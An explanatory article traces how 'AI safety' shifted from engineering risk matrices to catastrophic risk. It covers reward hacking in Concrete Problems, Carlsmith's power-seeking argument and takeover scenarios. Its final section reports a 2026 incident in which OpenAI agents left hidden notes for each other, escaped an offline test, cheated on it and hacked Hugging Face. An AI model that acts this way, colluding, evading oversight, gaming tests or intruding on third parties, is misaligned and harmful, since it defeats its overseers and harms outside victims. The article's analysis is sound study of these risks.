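# What "AI safety" means: from physical and psychological harm to catastrophic risk

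## Safety, harm and severity before AI

AI safety is the study and practice of preventing artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Researchers, companies and governments use the phrase in different ways. Some mean preventing a robot from injuring a worker, or a chatbot from worsening a user's depression. Others mean preventing the large-scale spread of false information, AI that helps someone build a biological weapon, or AI systems that people can no longer control. Much of the disagreement is about which of these harms count as "safety" problems and which deserve the most work.

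"Safety" had a fairly settled technical use before that disagreement began. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025) reports that system safety, the branch of engineering that tries to keep complex machinery from hurting people, became widespread in nuclear power, aviation and similar industries between the 1950s and the 1980s. AI researchers adopted many of its methods and much of its vocabulary. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) therefore uses the engineers' definition as the baseline for its argument that the concept has since broadened.

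### Safe means tolerable risk

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish technical standards for most of the world's industries, and a guide to help the committees that write them use the same terms. The current edition, *Safety aspects* (2014), defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as how probable a harm is combined with how severe it would be. The probability depends on how often people are exposed to the hazard, how often something goes wrong, and whether they can get out of the way when it does.

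Under this definition, a safe machine can still hurt people. ISO and IEC note that the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from every hazard. They ask standards writers not to use "safe" and "safety" as adjectives where they add no information, for example by writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

The first edition of the guide, ISO/IEC's *Guidelines for the inclusion of safety aspects in standards* (1990), separated the question of how much risk there is from the question of how much is tolerable. The first is empirical and scientific, while the second depends on the society that has to live with the risk. For example, an engineer can estimate that a metal press will crush one hand every forty years, but she can't determine from that estimate alone whether the risk is acceptable.

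Industries define "catastrophic" differently. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies airliners, defines a catastrophic failure in *System Design and Analysis* (2024) as one that kills two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Such a failure should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours, or some 114,000 years of continuous flight, and no single fault may be enough to cause it. The US military uses a lower threshold. Under the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), one death or a loss of $10 million is catastrophic. Even in the rarest probability band, generally less than one in a million, a catastrophic mishap is rated a "medium" risk, which an official with the proper authority must formally accept.

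### A robot in a warehouse

Engineers often make these judgements with a matrix, a table that sets severity against likelihood. A well-known example comes from IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions. The version below follows IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1997), the final draft of the standard's fifth part. The roman numerals are from the IEC, which left most of the numerical values open because each sector has to set its own. It suggested only that "frequent" could mean more than ten times a year and that a "critical" outcome could be one death or several severe injuries. The other bands and all the figures about robots that follow are illustrative.

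| How often it happens at one site | Catastrophic (several deaths) | Critical (one death) | Marginal (one severe injury) | Negligible (bruises) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: more than 10 times a year | I | I | I | II |
| Probable: from 10 times a year to once in 10 years | I | I | II | III |
| Occasional: once in 10 to 100 years | I | II | III | III |
| Remote: once in 100 to 1,000 years | II | III | III | IV |
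| Improbable: once in 1,000 to 10,000 years | III | III | IV | IV |
| Incredible: more rarely than that | IV | IV | IV | IV |

Class I risks are intolerable. Class II risks are undesirable, and tolerable only if reducing them is impracticable or would cost far more than the improvement is worth. Class III risks are tolerable if reducing them further would cost more than the improvement is worth, and class IV risks are negligible.

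Suppose a warehouse uses wheeled robots to carry tall shelving units to the workers who pack orders. About five times a year, a worker at a packing station catches their fingers between shelf and frame and bruises them. The injury is probable and its severity is negligible, so the risk falls in class III. The company has already padded the frames. Slowing every robot would prevent the remaining bruises but cost far more than they do, so the company accepts the risk.

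The other hazard is on the floor, where workers walk among the robots about 1,000 times a year to fetch goods that have fallen off the shelves. On one trip in 1,000, a loaded robot heads straight for the worker, and one time in five the worker fails to get clear and dies. That gives 0.2 deaths a year (1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/5), or one every five years. The bruises happen 25 times as often, but this hazard is the one in class I, and the company has to reduce it.

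ISO/IEC say to reduce risk first by changing the design, then by adding guards and protective devices, and then by giving users instructions, because guards fail and people ignore instructions. So the company first fits deeper shelves. Fewer goods fall, trips onto the floor drop to 100 a year, and expected deaths drop to 0.02 a year, or one every fifty years, which puts the risk in class II.

The company then adds a gate that cuts the robots' power whenever somebody opens it. Suppose the company wants no more than one death in 1,000 years, which is class III. To find how reliable the gate must be, the IEC rule divides the tolerable frequency by the frequency without the gate. Here that is 0.001 / 0.02, or 0.05, so the gate may fail at most one time in twenty.

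Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), once gave its inspectors figures for weighing the cost of a safety measure against its benefit. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, an HSE document on major chemical hazards, since withdrawn, values preventing one death at about £1.65 million at 2008 prices. The gate prevents 0.019 deaths a year, or 0.38 over twenty years, a benefit of roughly £627,000. If it costs £200,000, the company plainly has to install it. Even at £1 million, the company would have difficulty justifying a refusal, because the cost would be only 1.6 times the benefit and HSE mentioned ratios of up to ten before a cost becomes "grossly disproportionate". HSE expected a higher ratio for higher risks.

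A second, independent sensor could prevent at most the last 0.001 deaths a year, a benefit worth £33,000 over twenty years. If the sensor also costs £200,000, the company does not have to install it, and the remaining risk is tolerable under the class III test.

It has then knowingly accepted one death in 1,000 years. That is a remote risk for one site, but a firm with 1,000 such warehouses should expect a death every year. The risk from the same robot and gate can look very different when counted per site, per hour or per company, and the matrix does not specify which count to use. The IEC expected regulators, the firms that create a risk and the people exposed to it to agree on the tolerable frequencies.

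### Which harms counted

A matrix ranks only the harms that people enter in it. In the 1990 guide, ISO/IEC defined harm as physical injury, or damage to health or property. The second edition, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (1999), added damage to the environment. Fearnley and colleagues connect the growing attention to ecological damage and pollution with the climate crisis, especially in transport and energy. In 2014 ISO/IEC dropped the word "physical", so harm now includes any injury or damage to people's health, as well as damage to property or the environment.

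There were decent reasons to keep safety focused on physical damage to people, property and the environment. Almost everyone agrees that broken bones are bad, so physical harm is politically neutral to regulate, as Fearnley and colleagues point out. Inspectors can also observe and count it. This let the Department of Defense put very different losses on one scale, with permanent total disability, irreversible damage to the environment and a $10 million loss all in the top category. Discrimination and damage to a country's elections have no obvious place on such a scale.

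Even among physical injuries, whether a workplace looks safer can depend on which injuries are counted as severe. Brad Greenwood, Gordon Burtch and Kiron Ravindran compared Amazon's robotic warehouses with its traditional ones, counting an injury as severe if the worker missed work because of it. According to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025), severe injuries were 40% lower at the robotic sites, while non-severe ones, such as sprains and repetitive strain, were 77% higher. Someone who tracked only lost workdays would conclude that the robots made the job safer. The military's severity table draws the same distinction, placing an injury that causes a lost workday in the third category and one that does not in the lowest.

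An earlier count suggests the opposite. OnLabor's *Amazon’s Approach to Robotics Is Seriously Injuring Warehouse Workers* cites a report that put the serious injury rate at Amazon's robotic sites in 2019 at 7.9 per 100 workers, more than 54% higher than at its other sites. The two counts may use different definitions of "serious", and comparing sites in a single year cannot separate the effect of the robots from other differences between the buildings. The 40% figure therefore doesn't settle how robots affect warehouse safety, but the answer does depend on the definitions used.

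### Psychological harm at the edge

Fearnley and Habli include severe psychological injury in the traditional scope of safety engineering and name trauma as one of its core concerns, along with death, breaks and burns. Their example, though, is traumatic brain injury, which is damage to tissue. Engineers mostly considered milder mental states as causes of accidents. For example, a cockpit display crowded with information tires and distracts a pilot, who then reacts late, and the aircraft crashes.

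On the FAA's severity scale, a failure that overloads the crew until they "cannot be relied upon to perform their tasks accurately or completely" counts as hazardous, one step below catastrophic. A failure that kills a small number of passengers gets the same rating and has the same permitted probability, about one in ten million per flight hour. The scale rates crew workload this severely because an overloaded crew may crash the aircraft. For passengers, it runs from inconvenience through physical discomfort and physical distress to injury and death, with no separate step for terror.

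Fearnley and colleagues want AI safety to cover physical and psychological harm but nothing further, and they describe psychological harm as peripheral in traditional practice. The warehouse study supports that description. Some workers at the robotic sites reported burnout from the pace and repetition, and others said they "zone out". On a conventional matrix, zoning out would matter if it led somebody to step in front of a robot, but burnout would probably not appear. The 2014 definition leaves room for burnout, which can reasonably count as damage to health, but it provides no way to compare the severity of burnout with that of a broken arm.

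### Sorting by severity and sorting by type

The matrix sorts risks by severity and likelihood, regardless of cause. A crushing and an electrocution with the same toll and frequency go in the same cell. Engineers also sort hazards by type. The ISO/IEC guide of 1990 lists mechanical, electrical, thermal, fire, chemical, biological and radiation hazards, so that a committee does not overlook one. Engineers use the list of types to find hazards and the matrix to decide which to reduce first.

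People have often divided AI safety by type of risk. According to Fearnley and colleagues, the discussion paper for the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit divided risks into societal harms, misuse and loss of control. This approach groups a forged school essay with a nerve agent if both count as misuse. Sorting by severity separates them, but groups the nerve agent with a failed dam, although their causes differ.

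Several terms for types of harm and risk recur throughout the debate. An accident is harm from an AI system that nobody intended. Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes using an AI system. CBRN refers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or materials. Misuse involving these is the form that governments and AI companies test for most closely. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects.

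Of these, only the accident fits easily into the older framework. The military standard defines a mishap as unintentional harm. The ISO/IEC guides include "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but the term covers predictable human behaviour that the supplier did not intend, such as a child climbing on a shelf. If a worker reprograms a robot to run down a colleague, the police handle it as a crime, and nobody uses equipment failure rates to estimate how often it will happen.

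Existential risk is also hard to place on the matrix. The top severity category begins at one death or a few, so human extinction would share a category with a refinery accident that killed several people. Its frequency is hard to estimate too. The IEC method uses comparable situations, databases of past failures or predictive calculation, and the first two contain no cases of human extinction. ISO/IEC caution standards writers that the absence of past incidents does not necessarily mean that the risk is low.

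## "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and the research field that followed

Some of the earliest research to use the phrase "AI safety" was about human extinction, the risk that fits the engineers' matrix worst. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2013) proposed "AI safety engineering" as the name of a new field. He described AI safety research as already under way, with the common theme of how to keep a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any human, locked in sealed hardware. Even so, people often credit him with coining "AI safety" in the 2011 conference talk on which the chapter is based.

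Yampolskiy suggested asking such a system only "safe questions". For example, a scientist with two possible cures for cancer, each of which takes three years to test, might ask the AI which to test first. She could find the answer without the AI by testing both, and the reply is a single bit, which leaves little room for a hidden message. Yampolskiy also wanted review boards to restrict research that might lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can solve problems of any kind, because AGI could make humankind "unnecessary and so subject to extinction". He saw no such danger in software with a narrow task, such as sorting mail.

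Yampolskiy borrowed the word "safety" from engineering but defined it more strictly. ISO/IEC call something safe when the remaining risk is tolerable, while he wanted every generation of a self-improving system to supply a proof of its own safety that outsiders could check, though he doubted anyone would get one. In *Roman Yampolskiy on AI Safety Engineering*, an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligent AI, he expected at best a "probabilistically safe system" and argued that fully autonomous machines can never be safe. Airliners would not meet his standard either, because the FAA certifies them based on probability.

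In 2015 thousands of people, many of them AI researchers, signed an open letter on "robust and beneficial" AI and how to reap its benefits "while avoiding the potential pitfalls". Someone could endorse that wording without worrying about extinction. A year later Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) cited the letter and its 8,600 signatures in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and offered machine learning researchers something narrower, a list of problems ready for experiments.

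### Five ways for a cleaning robot to go wrong

Amodei and colleagues at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley wrote about accidents, and noted that people often called reducing accident risk "AI safety" in public discussions. They defined an accident as a case where a designer has some objective or task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the resulting system does something harmful and unexpected. The definition sets no minimum amount of harm.

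"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts accidents by where the design process went wrong, rather than by severity or type of harm. An office robot that washes a pet with soap goes in the same group as a system that overloads a power grid, because both fail in situations unlike those they were trained on.

Many of the examples in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" involve reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. The running example is a robot that cleans an office.

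Two of the five problems arise when the designer rewards the wrong thing. The first is negative side effects. Suppose the robot earns 100 points for moving a box across a room and loses one point for every second it takes. Going around a vase in its path would take three extra seconds, so the robot knocks the vase over and saves three points. The designer could subtract points for breaking the vase, but she would then have to list everything else in the building that the robot should leave alone.

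Amodei and colleagues therefore considered a general penalty for change, proportional to the distance *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀) between the room's current state and its starting state. If the robot loses ten points for breaking a vase, it goes around the vase. But it also loses points when a person moves a chair, so it has a reason to stop people from moving chairs. The designer can instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. This removes the chair problem, but "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is holding a heavy box.

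In reward hacking, the robot earns its reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. If the designer rewards it for seeing no mess, it can switch off its camera, cover the mess so that it can't see it, or hide from people who might point out more.

The problem of scalable oversight comes up when the designer knows what she wants but can't check for it often. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones. It could ask the office workers about every object, but that would take longer than cleaning the office, so it has to learn the difference from a few answers.

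The remaining two problems concern learning. Safe exploration means trying new actions without causing a disaster. For example, the robot should experiment with ways of mopping but never put a wet mop in an electrical socket. Designers can let it practise in a simulator, or only where it could recover from its worst possible action. A drone, for instance, can experiment when it is flying high enough for somebody to correct a mistake in time. Designers can also have a person approve risky actions, but this again depends on human oversight, which is scarce.

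The fifth problem is distributional shift, a difference between the situations a system learned from and those it meets later. Suppose wet floors make up 1% of situations in the office where the robot trained and 10% in the factory where it will work. The designer can give each wet-floor example ten times its normal weight in training. The weight is *p*\*(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*), the frequency of situation *x* in the new place divided by its frequency in the old one. If the office had no forklifts, the weight for forklift situations would require dividing by zero, and no weighting can help. The method also assumes that the right response to a situation is the same in both places. Amodei and colleagues call that assumption untestable and warn that it could lead to silent failures, in which the robot is confident but wrong.

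"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" expresses strong support for work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, but does not cover it. Near the end, the paper lists most of these subjects again under "related problems in safety", together with "abuse", its word for misuse. It therefore treats discrimination and deliberate attacks as related to its subject and does not deny that they are safety problems. It argues that extreme scenarios involving superintelligence are unnecessary for a useful discussion of accidents and could make it speculative and imprecise. It calls small accidents a very concrete threat and the risk of larger ones "more difficult to gauge".

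Later agendas were broader. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a 2022 survey by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues added monitoring and "systemic safety", which includes dangers in a system's surroundings, such as cyberattacks that AI makes worse.

### Krueger's account of the change

David Krueger, an AI researcher and a founding research director of the British government's AI Safety Institute, thinks the shift in focus from extinction to accidents like broken vases was strategic. In his view, the phrase "AI safety" caught on around 2015 as part of an effort to make work on existential risk respectable by widening it to include problems like stopping self-driving cars from crashing. He gives *Concrete Problems* as an example. Others thought this diluted the term and popularised "AI existential safety" in response. Krueger recalls that Yarin Gal, who held the same post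 at the institute, described his own field as AI safety but did not use the longer label.

Documents from the time support the claim that the meaning of "AI safety" widened, and roughly support its date. Yampolskiy's chapter shows that the phrase predates 2015 and that he used it mainly for superintelligence, but by 2016 he had broadened his usage. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) put the failures of existing AI systems under the same heading as those of future general AI, which it expected to have a "fundamentally different impact". Research also grew at about the same time, with Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, finding a significant increase in activity since 2015.

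The motive is harder to establish. Amodei and colleagues gave a different reason for their choice of problems. They said that researchers could run experiments on them immediately and that the results would probably help with both short-term and long-term risks. The two explanations are compatible, since avoiding what critics call speculation also makes a paper more respectable. Krueger was close to events, and Amodei and colleagues thank him for detailed feedback.

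But *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which he co-wrote, gives a plainer explanation. Most work that could reduce existential risk also bears on smaller problems, so researchers tend to explain it through those problems to be concrete. He and his co-author called this "a feature, not a bug". The widening is well documented, but the evidence that a wish for respectability drove it is one participant's later interpretation.

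The older meaning of "AI safety" remained in use alongside the new one. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) defines the field by the long-term risks of creating AGI, and in the next sentence calls *Concrete Problems* a landmark.

### Accidents outside the laboratory

Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, looked for real cases of three of the five problems. They concluded that the agenda attributed failures to the machine's objective or training, when real accidents often resulted from how people built, supervised and used the machine.

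As their example of the safe exploration problem, they chose cars that learn on public roads. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The software had not identified her as a pedestrian because she was crossing outside a crosswalk, and the operator was looking at a phone. Uber already had a safeguard against inattentive operators, which was that managers could review how they behaved on their drives. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that managers rarely did so, and blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture".

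The second car was a Tesla on Autopilot, which hit a truck in Florida in May 2016 after the system failed to distinguish the truck's white side from the sky. The driver could have taken over, so the car had the override that safety researchers ask for. Investigators pointed to the driver's over-reliance on the automation and to Tesla's ineffective checks on his attention.

These two cases strongly support the criticism. They also show AI researchers using a narrower idea of safety than the engineers they borrowed it from. The ISO/IEC guides already account for failed guards and ignored instructions.

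The other cases are weaker. For scalable oversight, Raji and Dobbe chose a cancer adviser based on IBM's Watson, on which a Houston hospital spent $62 million over five years. Privacy laws kept patient records out of reach, so Watson was trained on guidelines and journals. In 2018 regulators approved a new drug based on data from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their guidelines for lung cancer, but four cases were too few to change Watson's advice. That looks more like distributional shift than a lack of oversight. Raji and Dobbe also present the programme's closure as a result, although the hospital had already stopped working with IBM in 2017.

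Raji and Dobbe chose Netflix as their example of side effects, because it faced a lawsuit for exposing subscribers' viewing records in a contest to improve its recommendations. They also cited the badly paid workers who label disturbing material for AI companies, and the harm computing does to the climate. None of these is an accident as Amodei and colleagues define it, because no system departed from what its designer intended, so the examples show which harms the definition excludes. Raji and Dobbe picked their four cases to fit the problems, so the cases can't show how often organisations, rather than objectives, are to blame.

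### Measuring the field

Measuring AI safety research requires deciding what belongs to it. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) starts from a community that had formed around existential risk, AI safety and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. The paper studies the community's "epistemic culture", the shared habits by which a group decides what counts as knowledge. It examines four ways the community's ideas develop and spread: online community-building (including career advice and web forums), AI forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

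Ahmed and colleagues describe one group and deliberately leave out parallel communities. Their account can show how people who worry about extinction came to share a vocabulary, but it can't show that "AI safety" means the same thing to roboticists, who weren't in the sample. The group's usage does reach several sectors, though. A notice for a talk at Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, describes the group's members as spread across the tech industry, academia and policy organisations.

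For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched the databases Web of Science and Scopus for papers that combined a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term for a stage in a system's life, such as design or deployment. The search closed on 1 November 2023 and produced 2,666 papers. They added 117 by following citations from eleven influential works, including *Concrete Problems*. After screening, they kept 383 papers that focused on AI, gave the need for safe AI as a motive and had lessons beyond one narrow application.

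Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The largest group was about noise and outliers, such as classifiers that fail when their inputs or training labels contain errors. The smallest, "undesirable behaviour", contained the work on systems that resist correction or modify themselves, along with a few papers directly about existential risk. They concluded that the literature contradicts the popular association of AI safety with extinction.

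Their search terms partly explain that result. "Robust" is a standard word for methods that cope with noisy data, so searching for it finds many papers about noise, including some whose authors never called their work AI safety. The search included no term for fairness or bias, so it is a poor measure of how much of that work counts as safety. It also left out most preprints and the forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, which Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh call central for certain communities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia. A sample of mainly peer-reviewed papers will undercount their work. Still, the review shows that a large body of research on safe AI has little to do with extinction.

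Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers write papers together. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard irrelevant matches. This left 6,442 papers, of which 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords and 609 both. Among the 4,564 people with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of co-authorship links joined two people from the same field, compared with about half if safety and ethics authors had paired up at random.

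That percentage is hard to interpret because it is unclear how the calculation treats people who work on both subjects. Roytburg and Miller classify 2,328 of the 4,564 authors, just over half, as "mixed" because their papers matched keywords from both lists. Yet the reported figures cover only two groups. The share of links that stay within the field is 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. For every link between the fields, that means 0.735/0.265 = 2.77 links within safety and 0.682/0.318 = 2.14 within ethics. Together these are 4.91 of every 5.91 links, or 83.1%. The calculation must therefore either omit the mixed authors or assign each of them to one field. Omitting them would remove the people most likely to work across both fields, and assigning them would count people who publish on both subjects as belonging to only one.

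Their other measures suggest a smaller gap. Five or fewer co-authorship links connect 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled at random. The figure is 23.6% for pairs of safety researchers but only 15.0% for pairs of ethics researchers, so ethics researchers are less connected to one another than to safety researchers.

Roytburg and Miller also stress that 58.0% of the shortest paths between the fields run through the best-connected 1% of authors. That share is still 52.9% when the safety and ethics labels are shuffled, so most of the concentration comes from the shape of the network rather than from the labels. The divide is real, but its size is uncertain and would be easier to judge against the same figures for another pair of neighbouring fields.

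Roytburg and Miller's choice of keywords also decides some of the disputed questions in advance. Their ethics list includes "misinformation", "hate speech" and "job automation". Their safety list, compiled partly from surveys organised around the five problems of *Concrete Problems*, includes "AI misuse", "jailbreaking" and "existential risk". A researcher who regards misinformation as a safety problem can therefore be counted under ethics. Finding out what researchers mean by "AI safety" would require collecting papers that use the phrase and recording which harms the papers associate with it. Even researchers' own definitions might mislead. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that many researchers would define the field as preventing harm from AI, yet often treat bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal to it.

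## The 2023 statement on extinction and the fear of losing control

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which brought the oldest worry in AI safety, human extinction, to a much wider public. It called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signers. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The forum post *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs top academics* notes that nobody from Meta's leadership signed. It also expresses the hope that the statement would move extinction into the "Overton window", the range of views people can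 voice in public without seeming extreme.

Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, was also the first author of *Concrete Problems*, which had called extreme scenarios unnecessary for a useful discussion of accidents.

A pandemic can start without anyone intending it, whereas governments build nuclear weapons on purpose, but both could kill vast numbers of people. By comparing AI to them, the statement classified AI risk by severity and set the bar far above the one death that can count as catastrophic for the US military. Because it didn't specify a cause, it could be signed both by people who feared a chatbot helping to design a virus and by people who feared a machine that nobody could switch off. However, it gave no probability, which is part of the engineers' definition of risk.

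The comparison also changed who would have to act, from manufacturers, who can pad a robot's frame, to governments, which alone can negotiate an arms treaty. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, drew that conclusion in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, where he asked for the same level of effort the world had put into preventing nuclear war.

### From Wiener to Bostrom's grid

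In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in the journal *Science* that people might start a machine that acts too fast for them to interrupt. He wrote that they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He cited "The Monkey's Paw", a story in which a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Arthur Samuel, who had written a famous draughts-playing program, replied in the same journal that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will of its own. That is a weak answer to Wiener, since the monkey's paw has no will either and still does harm by granting exactly what the father asked for.

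Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute now called MIRI, began working on the problem in 2001 under the name "friendly AI". He doubted that people could confine something much more intelligent than themselves. He wanted designers to build a machine that would want to help people and keep wanting to as it rewrote its own code.

In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the worst outcome its own category in a grid that sorts risks by how many people they affect (scope) and how severe they are (intensity).

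| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | Death |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Unlike the engineers' matrix, Bostrom's grid separates the end of humanity from an explosion that kills several people. He left out likelihood but noted that it could be added as a third dimension. Much of safety engineering consists of learning from errors, but Bostrom argued that trial and error cannot work for existential risks because nobody gets to learn from the error.

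### The argument, step by step

The statement's signers did not explain how AI would cause extinction. In 2021 another philosopher, Joe Carlsmith, set out the usual argument in six steps and estimated how likely each was to happen by 2070, assuming the earlier steps had happened.

He gave a 65% chance to the first, that it becomes possible and affordable to build systems that outperform the best people at important tasks, make plans, and understand what they would gain from power over people. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" that even very capable AI will spread through the economy over decades, which leaves time to adapt. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, attributes the essay's popularity mainly to wishful thinking. AI capabilities have advanced quickly. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI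 board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Paul Christiano, a co-author of *Concrete Problems* who recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, points to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems produced in about a month. Those results are weak evidence of how fast hospitals or ministries will hand over decisions.

The next condition is that companies have a strong incentive to build such systems (80%). Companies now sell agents that pursue a task for hours, which greatly weakens critics' earlier objection that narrow tools without goals of their own could do most of the useful work.

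Carlsmith gave a lower probability, 40%, to the claim that systems that don't seek power in unintended ways would be much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use. AI systems might seek power because staying switched on and having money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any goal. For example, a machine can't fetch the coffee if somebody switches it off. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. It is central to the argument, yet only 21% of the AI experts surveyed for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) had heard of it.

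Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, has answered that the urge to dominate comes from our evolution as social animals and that machines need not have it. But the argument requires only that power be useful, which it can be even to a machine with no urge to dominate. A better objection is that the reasoning fits a system that single-mindedly pursues one outcome, and a model trained on human writing and feedback may not work like that.

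The fourth step is that some such system, once in use, seeks power and does more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%). Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a firm would give an unproven system that much responsibility, because it would first try the system on small jobs, where a machine that took its instructions too literally would fail. Christiano replies in Gibbs (2026), *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, that AI systems can detect when someone is testing them and adjust their behaviour. If so, good conduct on small jobs is weaker evidence than it would be for a new employee.

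The damage would then have to grow until nearly all of humanity had permanently lost power (40%). People own the data centres and can cut the electricity, but Christiano thinks an AI system could recruit human allies and confuse the public about whether the AI, a technology company or the government was to blame. This is a scenario, not evidence, and it assumes the system keeps running while people argue.

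Last, the loss of power has to amount to an existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith puts at 95%. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Bostrom says that people are made of useful resources and depend on many more, so a superintelligence that wanted those resources could create a world "in which humanity quickly becomes extinct". A system might also leave people alive, because sparing them would require few resources. Carlsmith's figure is high because he counts permanent disempowerment as a catastrophe even if everyone survives. His argument therefore supports a warning about losing control better than it supports the statement's warning about extinction. Some researchers also expect people to lose control through an accumulation of smaller harms, without any single takeover.

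Multiplying the six numbers gives 0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, or about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The result is very sensitive to the two steps he put at 40%, which concern how hard it is to build systems that don't seek power and whether the damage would spread to all of humanity. With his other four numbers unchanged, putting both at 80% gives 21%, and putting both at 10% gives 0.3%.

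### How critics answered the statement

Researchers who study bias and surveillance replied that the signers were warning about the wrong danger. In *Scientific American* that August, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna listed wrongful arrests, expanding surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography as harms that AI products were already causing. In a June editorial, *Nature* had asked people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

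Hinton responded the next day. According to the University of Toronto's *Risks of artificial intelligence must be considered as the technology evolves*, he said that people need to distinguish between AI's different risks, and that many in the technology industry had played down his warnings. Hendrycks had tried to pre-empt the criticism. In his press release, he named misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks and asked governments to confront the risk of extinction as well. On Twitter, he called addressing both kinds of risk a matter of "yes/and" rather than "either/or".

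The statement's wording supports that reply, because "alongside" places extinction beside other large risks, not above them. But the reply does not address whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, which is an empirical question. The critics had an advantage in 2023 because they could name people whom the police had wrongly arrested, while the signers had a six-step argument and no incident to cite.

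### The break-in at Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 lent support to the signers' concern. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack when the models broke out of the test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The account that follows comes mostly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

The trouble began in May, while OpenAI was training new research models. OpenAI had intended many of the agents, copies of a model working on separate tasks, to work alone and offline. Some found they could leave notes for one another in a shared internal service, and others found a way onto the internet. An OpenAI team noticed in late May, but the people in charge of responding did not learn how significant it was. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw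 warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents' traffic crashed the service. Security staff rebuilt it, which happened to erase the notes, and the tests resumed.

The test consisted of 898 hacking tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. By 8 July the agents had a new message board, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there came from those 198. They divided up the work, and some described themselves as a "swarm". Over the following days they ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data. The intrusion was mainly carried out by a research model that OpenAI had never planned to release. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own models on 20 July.

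When OpenAI (2026) first admitted its part on 21 July, it reported that the models had been trying to get the test's solutions. But according to the August account, most of the agents already had the correct answers, which they had obtained by cheating. They kept attacking Hugging Face because they believed the automatic grader would also check how they had found the answers. OpenAI's grader did not check this, so the break-in had no effect on their scores.

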